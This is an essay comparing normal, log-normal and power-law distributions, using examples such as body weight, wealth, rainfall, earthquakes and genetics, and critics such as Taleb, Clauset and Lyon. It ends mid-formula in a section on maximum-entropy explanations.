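Weight is the clearest case against the normal distribution among everyday body measurements. Downey, in *Extremes, Outliers, and GOATs*, examined the self-reported weights of about 400,000 American adults. In samples that large, the best-fitting normal distributions predict that the heaviest woman will weigh about 150 kg and the heaviest man about 167 kg. They actually weighed 286 kg and 290 kg. Log-normal distributions fitted most of the data almost perfectly, and their predictions for the heaviest people were closer but still too low.

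Birth weights, by contrast, are close to normal, so the lopsidedness develops later. Downey's explanation is proportional growth: people gain a percentage of their current weight each year rather than a fixed number of kilograms. He simulated this by multiplying birth weights by 40 random yearly growth factors, and the result was log-normal. In his first version, the simulated people gained 20 to 40 percent every year. At that rate, a 3.5 kg baby would weigh more than 100 tonnes by age 40. Downey says the model isn't realistic and then adjusts the rates to match the data. The simulation shows that proportional growth can produce the observed shape, but so could any other process that multiplies many independent factors.

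Geometry gives another reason to prefer the log-normal. If people differed in size but not in shape, their weight would be proportional to the cube of their height. The Dutch astronomer Jacobus Kapteyn pointed out in 1903 that if lengths are normally distributed, the corresponding areas and volumes can't have symmetric distributions. The cube of a log-normal quantity, however, is also log-normal, with s cubed, so the diameters and volumes of apples can both be log-normal even though they can't both be normal.

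A more popular argument is that heights and weights can't be negative, while a normal curve extends below zero. Gingerich traces a version of it to Galton, who wrote in 1879 that giants more than twice the average height would imply dwarfs "whose stature is less than nothing at all". But the tallest man on record was only about 1.6 times as tall as the average American.

The argument is stronger when the mean is fewer standard deviations from zero. In Downey's data, the mean height is 170.2 cm and the standard deviation is 11.0 cm, so zero is more than 15 standard deviations below the mean. A normal distribution gives a negative height a negligible chance, less than one in 10⁵³. The mean weight is 82.0 kg and the standard deviation is 21.2 kg, so zero is almost four standard deviations below the mean. A normal distribution would give about 19 of the 365,000 people in the sample a negative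 weight, though its error in the upper tail matters more.

Limpert and Stahel's rule is therefore sensible. If a quantity can't be negative, they count that against the normal distribution when the mean minus two standard deviations is below zero. But a quantity can pass this check without being normally distributed. Americans' weights pass easily, since two standard deviations below the mean is about 40 kg, but their distribution is clearly lopsided.

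### Do genes add or multiply?

When effects are small, adding and multiplying give nearly the same answer. Two increases of 1 percent make 2 percent if they add and 2.01 percent if they multiply. In general,

(1 + e₁)(1 + e₂)…(1 + eₙ) ≈ 1 + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

as long as the effects e₁, e₂, … are small and their total is well below 1.

In the earlier coin game, which used a factor of 1.1, sixty heads in 100 tosses turned $100 into $673. If each toss had added or removed $10 instead, the result would have been $300. But if each toss changes the money by only 0.4 percent, sixty heads give $108.31 when the changes multiply and $108.00 when they add. A hundred steps of that size produce an s of about 1.04, close to that of the women's heights. Whether the effects of genes on height add or multiply therefore makes little difference to the shape of its distribution.

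Commenters on the forum LessWrong disagreed about whether human ability is normally distributed. One argued that it is, because each gene for intelligence can work without the others, so their effects add up. This commenter attributed the huge differences in achievement mostly to luck, and thought people made up the stories about talent and willpower afterwards. Another commenter replied that many genes have multiplicative effects, gave the skewed distribution of vegetable sizes as an example, and cited the survey by Limpert, Stahel and Abbt. The first commenter later accepted that genetic effects are log-normal, but still thought there was a significant chance that luck explained most of the extremes.

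The change of mind was reasonable. Gingerich holds both that many small genetic differences add up and that the resulting traits are log-normal, which is consistent if the effects add on a logarithmic scale. But a log-normal distribution implies large differences in ability only if its spread is large, and neither commenter had an estimate of the spread.

IQ scores can't supply one, because test designers scale them to be normal. IQ also has no meaningful zero, which a log-normal needs because percentage increases mean nothing without one. Even age can need a different zero point. In the survey, the ages at which Danish women first married fit a log-normal only when counted from about age 12.

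### How much the top 1 percent can hold

The share of a log-normal total that comes from the top 1 percent depends on the distribution's spread, so when factors multiply, a few exceptional cases do not necessarily account for much of the total. A commenter with a background in finance made this point in a debate about differences in performance, held on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money. Log-normals are heavy-tailed by definition, but that definition describes what happens infinitely far out in the tail.

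The share can be calculated exactly. Write a log-normal quantity as m × e^(σz), where σ is ln s and z has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. To find shares of the total, weight each value of z by the size e^(σz) that goes with it. Since

e^(σz) × e^(−z²/2) = e^(σ²/2) × e^(−(z−σ)²/2),

the weighting moves the bell curve to the right by σ without changing its shape. The share of the total held by the top fraction q is therefore

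share = Φ(σ − z_q),

where z_q is the point that z exceeds with probability q. For the top 1 percent, z_q is 2.326.

At the lower end of the usual range in the survey, s is 1.4 and σ is 0.336, so the top 1 percent hold 2.3 percent of the total, which is Φ(−1.990). At the upper end, s is 3 and σ is 1.099, so they hold 11 percent, which is Φ(−1.228). The table also gives the figures for the women's heights and the chance of a value more than five standard deviations above the mean.

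| Distribution | Share of the top 1 percent | More than five standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, fitted to the women's heights | 1.1% | 1 in 3.5 million |
| Log-normal, s = 1.039 (the same heights) | 1.1% | 1 in 464,000 |
| Log-normal, s = 1.4 | 2.3% | 1 in 1,240 |
| Log-normal, s = 3 | 11% | 1 in 167 |

The normal and log-normal distributions for height give the top 1 percent the same share, but a value five standard deviations above the mean is more than seven times as likely under the log-normal. Both chances are tiny, and no realistic sample of heights would reveal the difference. With an s of 3, such a value is about 20,000 times as likely under the log-normal as under the normal, so the choice between them is decisive for a quantity with that spread. A forecaster who accepts that technical improvements multiply still needs to know their spread before calling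 a very large step negligible or likely.

A heavy-tailed distribution can be less top-heavy than a thin-tailed one. In the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero, the top 1 percent hold 3.6 percent of the total, more than under a log-normal with an s of 1.4. The commenter also simulated the product of two normally distributed factors, each with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, like IQ, and found that the top 1 percent held only about 1.6 percent of the total. People often picture performance as this kind of product, such as intelligence times effort. By contrast, the most uneven bird community in the survey has an s of 33, and by the formula its most abundant 1 percent of species would account for about 88 percent of the birds.

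The commenter wanted people to ask how heavy a distribution's tail is rather than whether it is heavy-tailed. One of the analysis's authors agreed that it was better to report the share of the top 1 percent, but defended the term "heavy-tailed". He or she argued that nobody proposes to give up the term "exponential growth", even though such growth can look like a straight line over a short period.

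The log-normal's tail is too thin for some quantities. The most common model of stock prices treats them as log-normal, but real markets produce extreme moves far more often than it predicts. That is why the commenter was used to thinking of the log-normal as "the stupidly-thin-tailed one". Multiplying factors can also produce a power law instead of a log-normal if the product can't fall below some minimum or if the number of factors is random.

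## The case that heavy tails govern the quantities that matter

From the 1960s onwards, Benoit Mandelbrot, the mathematician best known for his work on fractals, argued that market prices move far more wildly than standard models allow. Taleb later extended the argument to wars, fortunes and book sales. In their 2006 Financial Times article, *A focus on the exceptions that prove the rule*, the two distinguish mild randomness, in which no single observation noticeably changes the total, from wild randomness, in which one observation can outweigh all the others.

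Their example is a stadium with 1,000 people chosen at random. Adding the heaviest person you can think of raises the crowd's total weight by well under 1 percent. If Bill Gates joins instead, his fortune, which the article puts at close to $80 billion, makes up about 99.9 percent of the crowd's wealth. Mandelbrot and Taleb accept that the bell curve works very well for height, weight, calories eaten and a gambler's results at a casino. They are too generous about weight, whose distribution is clearly lopsided, but the concession shows that they care about whether the exceptions matter to the total, and not much about whether a quantity is exactly normal.

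They object to the usual practice of modelling ordinary cases first and treating exceptions as a minor correction. By their count, ten trading days produced 63 percent of the stock market's returns over 50 years. A model could describe all the other days well and still miss most of those returns.

A heavy-tailed quantity can also stay closer to its average than a normal one most of the time. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb estimates that between 75 and 95 percent of moves in financial markets fall within one standard deviation of the mean, compared with 68 percent for a normal distribution. He stresses that extreme events in such a distribution have larger consequences, and that it is wrong to think of them simply as more frequent.

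The article gives a simple rule for estimating how often larger falls occur. If the market falls by 5 percent in a day about once every two years and the tail index is 2, doubling the size of the fall makes it four times as rare. A 10 percent fall then comes about once every 8 years and a 15 percent fall once every 18 (the article misprints this as 16). With an index of 3, the intervals are 16 and 54 years. Under a normal distribution centred on zero, a 10 percent fall would come about once every 900,000 years. Choosing between an index of 2 and 3 therefore affects the estimate, but much less than choosing between either of them and a normal distribution.

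### What the tail index controls

For a power law with a minimum value of 1, the density is αx^(−α−1), and the mean and the mean square are

E[X] = ∫ x · αx^(−α−1) dx = α/(α − 1), if α > 1,

E[X²] = ∫ x² · αx^(−α−1) dx = α/(α − 2), if α > 2,

with both integrals running from 1 to infinity. If α is 2 or less, the second integral grows without limit, so the variance is infinite. If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite too. In general, the average of the kth power of X is finite only if k is less than α.

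Any actual sample has a finite average, but Newman explains that when a distribution's mean is infinite, the sample average never settles down. The largest of n values typically grows in proportion to n^(1/α). With an index α of 0.8, that is n^1.25, which grows faster than n, so the average tends to keep rising as the sample grows. With an index of 1.5, the largest value grows as n^0.67 and the average settles, but the standard deviation doesn't.

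Every real quantity has an upper limit. A war can't kill more people than are alive, and a fire can't burn more forest than there is. So, strictly speaking, the infinite means and variances are properties of the fitted curve, but they are still a good guide to how the data behave well below the limit.

Even a finite mean can be almost impossible to measure. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* considers a power law with an index of about 1.13, which roughly matches the saying that 20 percent of people own 80 percent of the land. Around nine in ten values lie below its mean. Taleb calculates that it would take about 100 billion observations to estimate this mean as reliably as 30 observations estimate the mean of a normal distribution.

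### Sums that do not become normal

The central limit theorem requires finite variance. Without it, a different theorem applies, the generalised central limit theorem. *Deep Kernel Posterior Learning under Infinite Variance Prior Weights* (2024) gives a textbook version. Let X₁, X₂, … be independent draws from one distribution with power-law tails on both sides:

P(X > x) ≈ cx^(−α) and P(X < −x) ≈ dx^(−α) for large x.

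Then there are constants aₙ and bₙ for which the distribution of (Sₙ − aₙ)/bₙ approaches a stable distribution. A distribution is stable if the sum of two independent draws has the same shape as one draw, apart from a shift and a change of scale. The limit has index equal to the smaller of α and 2, and its lopsidedness is (c − d)/(c + d). The normal distribution is the stable distribution with index 2 and the only one with finite variance. All the others have power-law tails.

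When α is below 2, bₙ is proportional to n^(1/α). If a single term exceeds a large x with probability cx^(−α), a sum of n terms exceeds x with probability of about ncx^(−α), because one huge term is enough. This equals c(x/n^(1/α))^(−α), so dividing the sum by n^(1/α) restores the original tail. *An elementary renormalization-group approach to the Generalized Central Limit Theorem* (Amir, 2019) uses scaling arguments of this kind to derive both this theorem and the corresponding one for the largest value.

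In practice, averaging removes much less noise. Cutting the typical error of an average to a tenth takes 100 times as much data when the variance is finite, but 1,000 times as much when the tail index is 1.5.

When the tail index is above 2, the ordinary central limit theorem applies again, but the tails converge slowly. For terms with an index of 3, the sum of n terms looks normal out to roughly √(ln n) standard deviations and keeps a power-law tail beyond that. The normal range extends to about 2.6 standard deviations for a thousand terms and 3.7 for a million.

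### How heavy tails arise

Small random events can produce a heavy tail if they do not simply add up. One way this happens is when things grow in proportion to their size but can't shrink below a minimum. Suppose firms can have sizes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each year a random third of the firms at every size double and the rest halve, except that firms of size 1 can't shrink. Without this floor, sizes would become roughly log-normal, with a spread that increases every year. The floor makes them settle into a fixed distribution instead. For the distribution to stay fixed, the number of firms moving up from size 1 to size 2 each year must equal the number moving down from 2 to 1. Since a third of the firms at size 1 move up and two thirds of those at size 2 move down, there must be half as many firms at size 2 as at size 1. The same reasoning gives half as many at 4 as at 2, and so on. The share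 of firms with size x or more is therefore 1/x, a power law with an index of 1.

If only a fifth of the firms double, each size has a quarter as many firms as the one below, and the index is 2. In general, if G is the random growth factor, the index is the positive α for which

E[G^α] = 1.

The index is therefore 1 whenever the average growth factor is 1. Cities' shares of a national population nearly meet this condition, because one city's share can grow only if others shrink. *Power Laws in Economics and Finance* (Gabaix, 2009) includes random growth among the mechanisms that yield power laws without delicate tuning.

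Preferential attachment, in which whatever is already large attracts more, also gives a power law. The statistician Udny Yule proposed it in 1925 to explain why a few genera of plants contain very many species. In his model, every species is equally likely to split, so a genus with k species gains new ones at a rate proportional to k. For every m species that join existing genera, one founds a new genus. If pₖ is the share of genera with k species, Newman shows that in the long run

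pₖ = (m/(m + 1)) × [(k − 1)pₖ₋₁ − kpₖ].

Here (k − 1)pₖ₋₁ represents genera growing to k species and kpₖ represents genera growing beyond k. Rearranging gives

pₖ/pₖ₋₁ = (k − 1)/(k + 1 + 1/m) = 1 − (2 + 1/m)/(k + 1 + 1/m).

For large k, a quantity proportional to k^(−(2 + 1/m)) shrinks at this rate from one k to the next, so the chance of exceeding k has a tail index of 1 + 1/m. Flowering plants have about three species per genus, so m is 2 and the predicted index is 1.5. Yule and a colleague had measured 1.5 ± 0.1. Newman thinks the close match is probably luck, since the model ignores extinction. But he reports that versions of the model are the most widely accepted explanation for city populations, personal incomes and citations.

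Cascades near a critical point produce power laws in a different way. In a simple model, each square of a huge grid independently has a tree with probability p, and lightning burns every tree connected to the one it strikes. If p is 0.3, the clusters of connected trees are small, and so are the fires. If p is 0.9, almost all the trees belong to one cluster. At a p of about 0.593, the average cluster size becomes infinite on an infinite grid, and no typical size remains except that of a single square. Large clusters then have the same size distribution at every magnification, a property only power laws have.

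Real forests are unlikely to have exactly the critical density by chance, but regrowth can keep them near it. Fires stay small while the forest is sparse, so it fills up until a giant cluster of trees forms, and then lightning destroys that cluster. The density therefore hovers around the critical point, which physicists call self-organised criticality. Fire sizes in the model follow a power law with an index of about 0.19, up to a limit set by the size of the grid. Sornette (2007), in *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems*, warns that researchers often infer self-organisation from a power law without good reason, because many other processes produce one too.

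Mixing normal distributions of different scales can produce heavy tails without any interaction. Suppose daily market returns are always normal, but with a standard deviation of 1 percent on 99 days in 100 and 5 percent on the remaining day. The overall standard deviation is about 1.1 percent. A gain of more than five times that has a chance of about 1 in 750, compared with 1 in 3.5 million for a single normal distribution. With only two scales, the tail eventually falls as fast as a normal one. A continuous range of scales can give a true power-law tail, which is how the Student t distribution arises.

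Differences in age can produce the range of scales. If firms grow continuously at a rate g and close at random at a rate λ, a firm must survive ln(x)/g years to reach x times its starting size. It does so with probability e^(−λ ln(x)/g), which equals x^(−λ/g), a power law with tail index λ/g. Growth of 5 percent a year and a closure rate of 6 percent a year give an index of 1.2. *A classification of natural and social distributions* (Benguigui and Marinov, 2015) cites work showing that a mixture of several log-normals also comes close to a power law for city sizes.

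### Measured tails

Newman's review and the later *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) fitted power laws to many of the same data sets. The table converts their exponents to tail indices.

| Quantity | Newman | Clauset and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Populations of American cities | 1.30 | 1.37 |
| Fortunes of the richest Americans | 1.09 | 1.3 |
| Battle deaths in wars, relative to population | 0.80 | 0.7 |
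| Intensity of solar flares | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Sales of bestselling books | 2.51 | 2.7 |
| Amplitude of California earthquakes | 2.04 | 0.64 |

The estimates agree fairly well, except for earthquakes. They imply infinite variance for cities and fortunes and an infinite mean for wars and solar flares.

The earthquake figures are so far apart that at least one must be wrong. Seismologists have long found that earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude. Magnitude is the base-10 logarithm of the amplitude, so this rule implies an index of about 1. Dividing Newman's 2.04 by the natural logarithm of 10 gives 0.89, which suggests that his calculation mixed natural and base-10 logarithms. The later figure of 0.64 comes from a fit that includes much smaller earthquakes, down to a magnitude of about 2.9, and a pure power law fits those data poorly.

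Gabaix includes stock market returns among the well-documented power laws, and studies of them usually find an index near 3. Mandelbrot's 1963 study of cotton prices had put the index at about 1.7. The later evidence supports his claim that the tails are heavy but goes against his claim that the variance is infinite.

### Is rainfall bell-shaped?

The sizes of individual showers follow a power law over a wide range, rather than the bell curve that Quanta Magazine's explainer suggests for backyard rainfall. *Rain*, a study based on minute-by-minute records, treats each unbroken run of rainy minutes as one event and adds up the water that fell. The power law holds from about 0.005 mm to 35 mm, with a density exponent of about 1.4. Each tenfold band of sizes therefore contains only about 40 percent as many showers as the band below it, but those showers are ten times as large, so together they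 deliver about four times as much water.

The same pattern appears in more than one place. *Universality of rain event size distributions* (2010) compared several locations using identical instruments and found all the reliable data sets consistent with a single exponent of 1.17. With that exponent, large showers matter even more, because each tenfold band of shower sizes delivers almost seven times as much water as the one below. *Scale Invariant Events and Dry Spells for Medium Resolution Local Rain Data* (2012) describes the evidence from ten sites in different climates as unambiguous. *A Complexity View of Rainfall* likens showers to earthquakes, because the atmosphere slowly stores energy from the sun as water vapour and releases it in bursts of all sizes. But the 2010 study calls its results only a possible sign of a critical point.

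Daily rainfall totals also have heavier tails than engineers have often assumed. In *How extreme is extreme?*, Papalexiou, Koutsoyiannis and Makropoulos (2013) compared the largest daily values in about 15,000 long records from around the world with four types of tail: Pareto (a power law), log-normal, Weibull and gamma. They found that the heavier tails generally fitted better, but they didn't test the normal distribution.

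Annual rainfall in a wet climate can still be close to normally distributed. The power law for shower sizes stops at a few centimetres of water, so their variance is finite, and a year's total is the sum of many showers. The bell curve for annual totals does not show how much water a single storm can bring.

### How many power laws survive testing

Claims about power laws used to depend mostly on a graph. A power law appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so researchers would plot a histogram, fit a line and read the exponent from its slope. When Clauset and colleagues tested this method on 10,000 artificial values drawn from a power law with a tail index of 1.5, the fitted line gave an index of about 0.4. They also found that samples of 100 values from a log-normal or an exponential distribution can look roughly straight on such a graph.

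They proposed a stricter procedure:

1. Pick a minimum value x_min, since most power laws hold only in the tail, and estimate the index from the n values above it by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the index that makes the data most probable. The formula is α = n/Σ ln(xᵢ/x_min).
2. Repeat this for other minimum values, and keep the one that gives the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. This is the largest gap between the share of the data below any value and the share that the fitted curve predicts.
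3. Generate a large number of artificial data sets from the fitted power law, typically a few thousand, and fit each one in the same way. The p-value is the share of them that lie farther from their own fitted curves than the real data do from theirs. Reject the power law if it is 0.1 or less.
4. Compare the power law with alternatives such as the log-normal by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the data are under one than under the other. A further test checks whether the difference could be due to chance.

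The fourth step is necessary because passing the third shows only that a power law is plausible. Another distribution might fit just as well.

The three applied this procedure to 24 data sets previously claimed to follow a power law. Seventeen passed the goodness-of-fit test. The seven that failed included earthquakes, forest fires and the fortunes of the richest Americans, even though wealth was the first subject in which power laws were studied. A power law that eventually gives way to a faster, exponential decline fitted almost a dozen data sets clearly better than a pure power law did.

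The comparison with the log-normal was mostly inconclusive. At the 10 percent level, the likelihood ratios favored one distribution over the other in only six of the 24 cases. The log-normal fit better in five. The power law fit better in the sixth, the sizes of files requested over the web, but it had already failed the goodness-of-fit test there. Only one data set, the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*, received the paper's top rating. Even there, the p-value of the comparison was 0.69, far too high to rule out the log-normal.

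Power laws are hard to tell apart from other heavy-tailed distributions, partly for mathematical reasons. On logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line and the density of a log-normal is a parabola, but a short stretch of a wide parabola also looks straight. Newman gives the example of a product of 100 random factors, each typically varying by a factor of e (about 2.7), which can look like a power law over more than four orders of magnitude. Sornette shows that the stretched exponential, whose tail falls as e^(−(x/d)^c) with c below 1, can imitate a power law as closely as you like over any finite range.

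Benguigui and Marinov surveyed 89 published distributions from many fields and classed 26 as power laws and 28 as log-normal or similar in shape. They reject the idea that power laws describe most such data. But they count a distribution as a power law only if it fits one across its whole range, whereas Mandelbrot and Taleb's argument is about the tail.

The sharpest dispute has been over networks. A network is scale-free if the number of links per member follows a power law, and for years many researchers treated such networks as the norm. In *Scale-free networks are rare* (2019), Anna Broido and Aaron Clauset tested nearly 1,000 social, biological, technological and other networks. Only about 4 percent met their strictest criteria, and for most networks a log-normal distribution fitted at least as well as a power law.

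Ivan Voitalov and colleagues (2019) replied in *Scale-free networks well done* that the test demanded an unrealistic purity. They define a power law by

P(X > x) = L(x)x^(−α),

where L(x) may vary, but so slowly that it doesn't change the index. Taleb uses the same definition. With estimators designed for such tails, they concluded that scale-free networks are not rare at all. Petter Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, traces much of the disagreement to the concept itself, which is clear in models of infinite size and blurry in real, finite networks.

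The looser definition is reasonable for a theory about tails, but it is harder to refute. L(x) could account for any departure from a power law in a finite data set, and the true tail might start beyond the largest observation.

### When a heavy tail is enough

Mandelbrot and Taleb's central claim can survive most of this criticism because it requires only heavy tails, not exact power laws. Clauset and colleagues concede that measuring how heavy the tail is may be enough for some purposes, such as assessing the risk that rare, large events will overload a network. An exponential distribution, which already has a heavier tail than the normal, did not fit any of the 24 data sets significantly better than a power law did.

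Taleb also warns against taking reassurance from log-normal data, since a log-normal with a large spread behaves like a very heavy-tailed distribution. If the logarithm has a standard deviation of 2, the top 1 percent of cases hold 37 percent of the total. Where that top 1 percent begins, the tail is falling like that of a power law with an index of 1.33, close to the figure for American cities. In a distribution that followed that power law throughout, the top 1 percent would hold 32 percent. The choice between the two hardly affects whether a few cases dominate, but a normal distribution would be badly wrong.

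The difference between the log-normal and the power law becomes important farther out in the tail. A value in the top 1 percent has about a 1 in 39 chance of being more than ten times the cutoff under the log-normal, and about 1 in 22 under the power law. The chance of it being more than 1,000 times the cutoff is 1 in 2.7 million under the log-normal and 1 in 10,000 under the power law. Sornette thinks even a power law can underestimate the largest events, because some systems produce a few giant ones, which he calls "kings", that are larger than the rest of the tail would suggest.

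Data rarely extend far enough into the tail to show which distribution it follows, and extrapolating means relying on a curve beyond the range where anyone has checked it. When two distributions fit the data equally well, Clauset and colleagues advise asking which one we would expect the underlying process to produce.

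## The case against any default

The normal, the log-normal and the power law are each associated with a causal explanation, and people who choose one of them as a default often assume its explanation without checking it. In *Why are Normal Distributions Normal?* (2014), the philosopher Aidan Lyon examines the most popular explanation, repeated in Quanta Magazine and many textbooks, that a quantity is normal because many small influences add up. If the weights of loaves of bread are normally distributed, the explanation needs premises about flour, water and ovens as well as the central limit theorem. Lyon argues that such premises are sometimes false and that, more often, nobody knows whether they are true. The same objections apply to the log-normal, since its explanation relies on the central limit theorem applied to logarithms.

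### Bread, steel and height

The bread example comes from a popular book by Leonard Mlodinow. In it, a baker aims for 1,000-gram loaves, but countless small causes add or subtract a few grams, so the weights should follow a normal distribution. Lyon lists the causes and finds only six that stand out: the weights of the flour, water, sugar, salt and yeast, and the weight of the water lost in baking.

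The causes are also unequal. Suppose the baker measures everything else precisely but judges the flour by eye. The flour is equally likely to be off by any amount up to 35 grams either way, while the other five causes each have a standard deviation of 2 grams. The flour then supplies about 95 percent of the variance, and the loaves' weights spread almost evenly over a range of about 70 grams instead of forming a bell curve. If the errors in the flour happen to be normal, the loaves' weights will be close to normal too, but the theorem doesn't explain why the flour errors are normal.

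Inequality among the causes matters more than their small number. Lyon's own illustration shows that the sum of four independent quantities, each with the same flat distribution, already looks very much like a bell curve except in the tails. The sum can never lie more than about 3.5 standard deviations from its mean.

An engineering textbook gives the same explanation for the strength of steel parts, listing as factors the percentages of manganese, chromium, nickel and silicon in the alloy, the heat treatment and the machining. The ingredients of bread can add up to a weight because they are all measured by weight, but a percentage of nickel and a heat treatment have no common unit, and no sum or product of them is a strength. Some transformation of the factors might add up correctly, but Lyon complains that writers rarely specify the factors, let alone show how they combine.

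For height, textbooks write

H = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ + W,

where each x is the effect of one pair of genes and W covers everything else. Lyon doubts that genes have separate effects to add. If one Wikipedia author writes a false line and another replaces it with three true ones, there is no fixed number of lines that each contributed to the article. Genes regulate one another in a similar way, so the contribution of one can depend strongly on others, and the theorem's requirement of independence fails.

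Treating each group of interdependent genes as one factor may not justify assuming a bell curve. If gene 3 depends on both gene 1 and gene 2, all three belong in the same group. In a densely connected network, the groups could grow until a few of them dominate the total.

### Which objections survive

Holmes and Ariew (2022), in *Statistical Autonomous Explanations and the Patterns of Nature*, accept Lyon's criticism and abandon the central limit theorem, partly because the factors rarely share one distribution. Lindeberg's version of the theorem doesn't require them to, but it does require that no single factor dominate. The baker who guesses at the flour is still a counterexample, because the amount of flour dominates the other factors.

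The steel objection is weaker than it looks. *Why are Normal Distributions Normal*, a blog post by an engineer who used to work on rockets, replies that heat treatment has a temperature and a duration, and that machining has tolerances and a surface finish. This supplies numbers but not a common unit. Calculus supplies the unit. If each factor stays close to its typical value cᵢ, then

strength ≈ typical strength + s₁(x₁ − c₁) + s₂(x₂ − c₂) + …,

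where sᵢ is the change in strength per unit change in xᵢ. Percentage points of nickel, multiplied by a change in strength per percentage point, give a strength, so the terms can add.

Effects may not simply add when their causes vary widely. *On confusing priors with models*, an essay critical of standard distributions, gives the example of strawberries, whose growth depends on light and water. If the two effects added, enough water would make up for total darkness, which it can't. The essay treats such interactions as typical of real processes. That is fair for strawberries grown in every possible climate, but not for steel parts from one production line, where conditions vary little.

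Another problem is that errors don't cancel when they all lie on the same side, however many there are. The engineer encountered this on the Commercial Titan rocket, where workers used acid to thin the domes of the fuel tanks and tended to pull each dome out as soon as it was within tolerance. The domes were therefore consistently heavier than the nominal figure. Other parts were slightly too thick for the same reason, and vibration calculations that ignored this were wrong by enough to affect the rocket's guidance.

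Whether the height objection succeeds depends on what "independent" means. The variants of two genes are independent if knowing which variant of one gene a person carries doesn't help predict the variant of the other. Genes with independent variants can still interact in the body, in which case their effects may not simply add up as the formula assumes. Geneticists handle this by assigning each variant its average effect across the population and putting the remainder in a separate interaction term. *Open problems in human trait genetics* (2022) reports a common view that genes interact constantly at the molecular level but that these interactions account for little of the variation between people.

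*Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits* (2008) shows how both can be true. In one of its models, two genes back each other up, so the trait differs only in people with two copies of the recessive variant at both genes. If every variant has a frequency of one half, average effects account for only about 27 percent of the genetic variance. If most variants are either rare or nearly universal, the expected share rises to about 80 percent, because a change in one gene then occurs against much the same genetic background in most people. The share falls towards zero when very many genes back one another up.

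For height, average effects seem to capture most of the genetic variation. According to *On the modelling of variance components in classical twin studies* (2025), twin studies attribute about 80 percent of the variation in height to genes, and average effects account for about 70 percent. For body mass index, the figures are 70 and 30 percent.

Other evidence supports Lyon. *Discovering non-additive heritability using additive GWAS summary statistics* (2024) tested 25 traits for interactions between nearby variants and found the strongest statistical evidence for height, although a statistically significant effect can be small. *Using machine learning to predict and analyze complex trait diseases* (2026) cites an analysis of 70 traits in which interactions contributed a quarter to a half as much variance as average effects, but the sample was too small for an accurate estimate.

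Interactions don't necessarily prevent a bell curve either. In *The infinitesimal model with dominance*, Barton, Etheridge and Véber (2023) prove that when a trait depends on many genes of small effect, the genetic part of the trait is close to normal within each family, even if a person's two copies of a gene interact. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, where M is the number of genes. Their earlier work covered some interactions between different genes.

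The proof applies to families, though, and Barton and colleagues stress that selection and population structure can make the distribution across a whole population far from normal. If two groups of very different heights settled in one village, heights within each family could follow a bell curve while heights across the village had two peaks. *Analysis of the steady solutions of the Fisher's infinitesimal model* (2026) says that many biologists assume normal populations as well as normal families, and that it is still not completely understood when this stronger assumption holds. So gene regulation doesn't rule out the usual explanation of height, but Lyon is right that the textbook version is incomplete.

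### The choice of variable

Lyon's next argument would apply even if every textbook explanation were correct. Suppose the heights of the men at a university are normally distributed with a mean of 175 cm. Define a new quantity, G, by adding 40 cm to every height below 175 cm and subtracting 40 cm from the rest. G has two humps with a wide gap between them, yet every gene and meal that influences height also influences G. So having many causes isn't enough to show that a quantity is normally distributed.

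G is contrived, but the theorem applies whether or not a quantity is natural, and natural quantities raise the same problem. Lyon quotes a 1969 paper by the biologist Arthur Koch, who noted, as Kapteyn had, that the length and weight of an object can't both be normal. Suppose the sides of some cubes are normal with a mean of 10 cm and a standard deviation of 1 cm. A cube with sides two standard deviations below the mean has a volume of 512 cubic centimetres, a cube with sides at the mean has 1,000, and a cube with sides two standard deviations above it has 1,728.

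The difference is much larger in the tail. The chance of being more than five standard deviations above the mean is 1 in 3.5 million for a cube's side and about 1 in 8,600 for its volume, with each measured against its own mean and standard deviation. Whether extremes are negligible therefore depends on which property of the same cubes one measures.

When the spread is small, the choice between a normal and a log-normal distribution hardly matters. The engineer simulated 1,000 cubes with sides of 1,000 mm, accurate to about 5 mm. Their volumes vary by only about 0.3 percent, and the two curves for them overlap almost exactly.

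Whether a heavy-tailed default fits also depends on which variable is measured. If lengths follow a power law with a tail index of 3, volumes proportional to their cubes follow one with an index of 1, so the lengths have a finite variance but the volumes have an infinite mean. Earthquake amplitudes roughly follow a power law, but magnitudes, which are logarithmic, roughly follow an exponential distribution, which is not heavy-tailed.

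Lyon concludes that the real question is why the quantities people tend to focus on are often normal. A forecaster's choice of quantity need not be arbitrary. If the damage from a flood depends on its volume, a normal distribution of water depths gives little reassurance about the damage.

### What a bell curve reveals about its cause

Lyon argues that when a quantity has many causes and is normally distributed, we could infer that the causes meet the theorem's conditions only if nothing else produced a normal distribution. Frank points out that nobody knows all the processes that do. In one version of the theorem, for example, each contribution may depend on all the earlier ones, provided its expected value given the past is zero and its variance remains finite. A free quantum particle can even have a normally distributed position without any adding up of causes.

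Lyon tentatively proposes instead that maximum entropy could describe what happens in the world, and not only what an observer should assume. The makers of a steel part set a target strength and an acceptable amount of error, which fixes the mean and the variance. They leave everything else to disorder, and the most disordered (highest-entropy) distribution with that mean and variance is normal. For height, natural selection would set the ideal and limit the spread. This explanation wouldn't depend on exactly how the causes combine, but it would depend on the choice of variable, as Lyon thinks a good explanation should.

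Lyon admits several gaps in the maximum-entropy explanation. To cover log-normal heights, someone would have to explain why evolution fixes the variance of the logarithm of height. The meaning of entropy is also unclear. If it measures an observer's information, it is hard to see how it could shape the heights of actual people. If it is the physical disorder of thermodynamics, someone has to show that bread and steel tend to maximise it. Lyon finds the normally distributed velocities of gas molecules suggestive but not conclusive.

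The steel example is also weak because factories often set a permitted range rather than a variance, and the maximum-entropy distribution for a range alone is flat. The rocket workers stopped at one edge of the range, so they produced neither a flat distribution nor a bell curve.

Frank's *The Common Patterns of Nature* (2009) generalises the approach. When many small processes combine, most of their details cancel, and the distribution reflects only the few facts that survive. If the process preserves the average of some function f(y), the distribution with the highest entropy is

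p(y) = k × m(y) × e^(−λf(y)).

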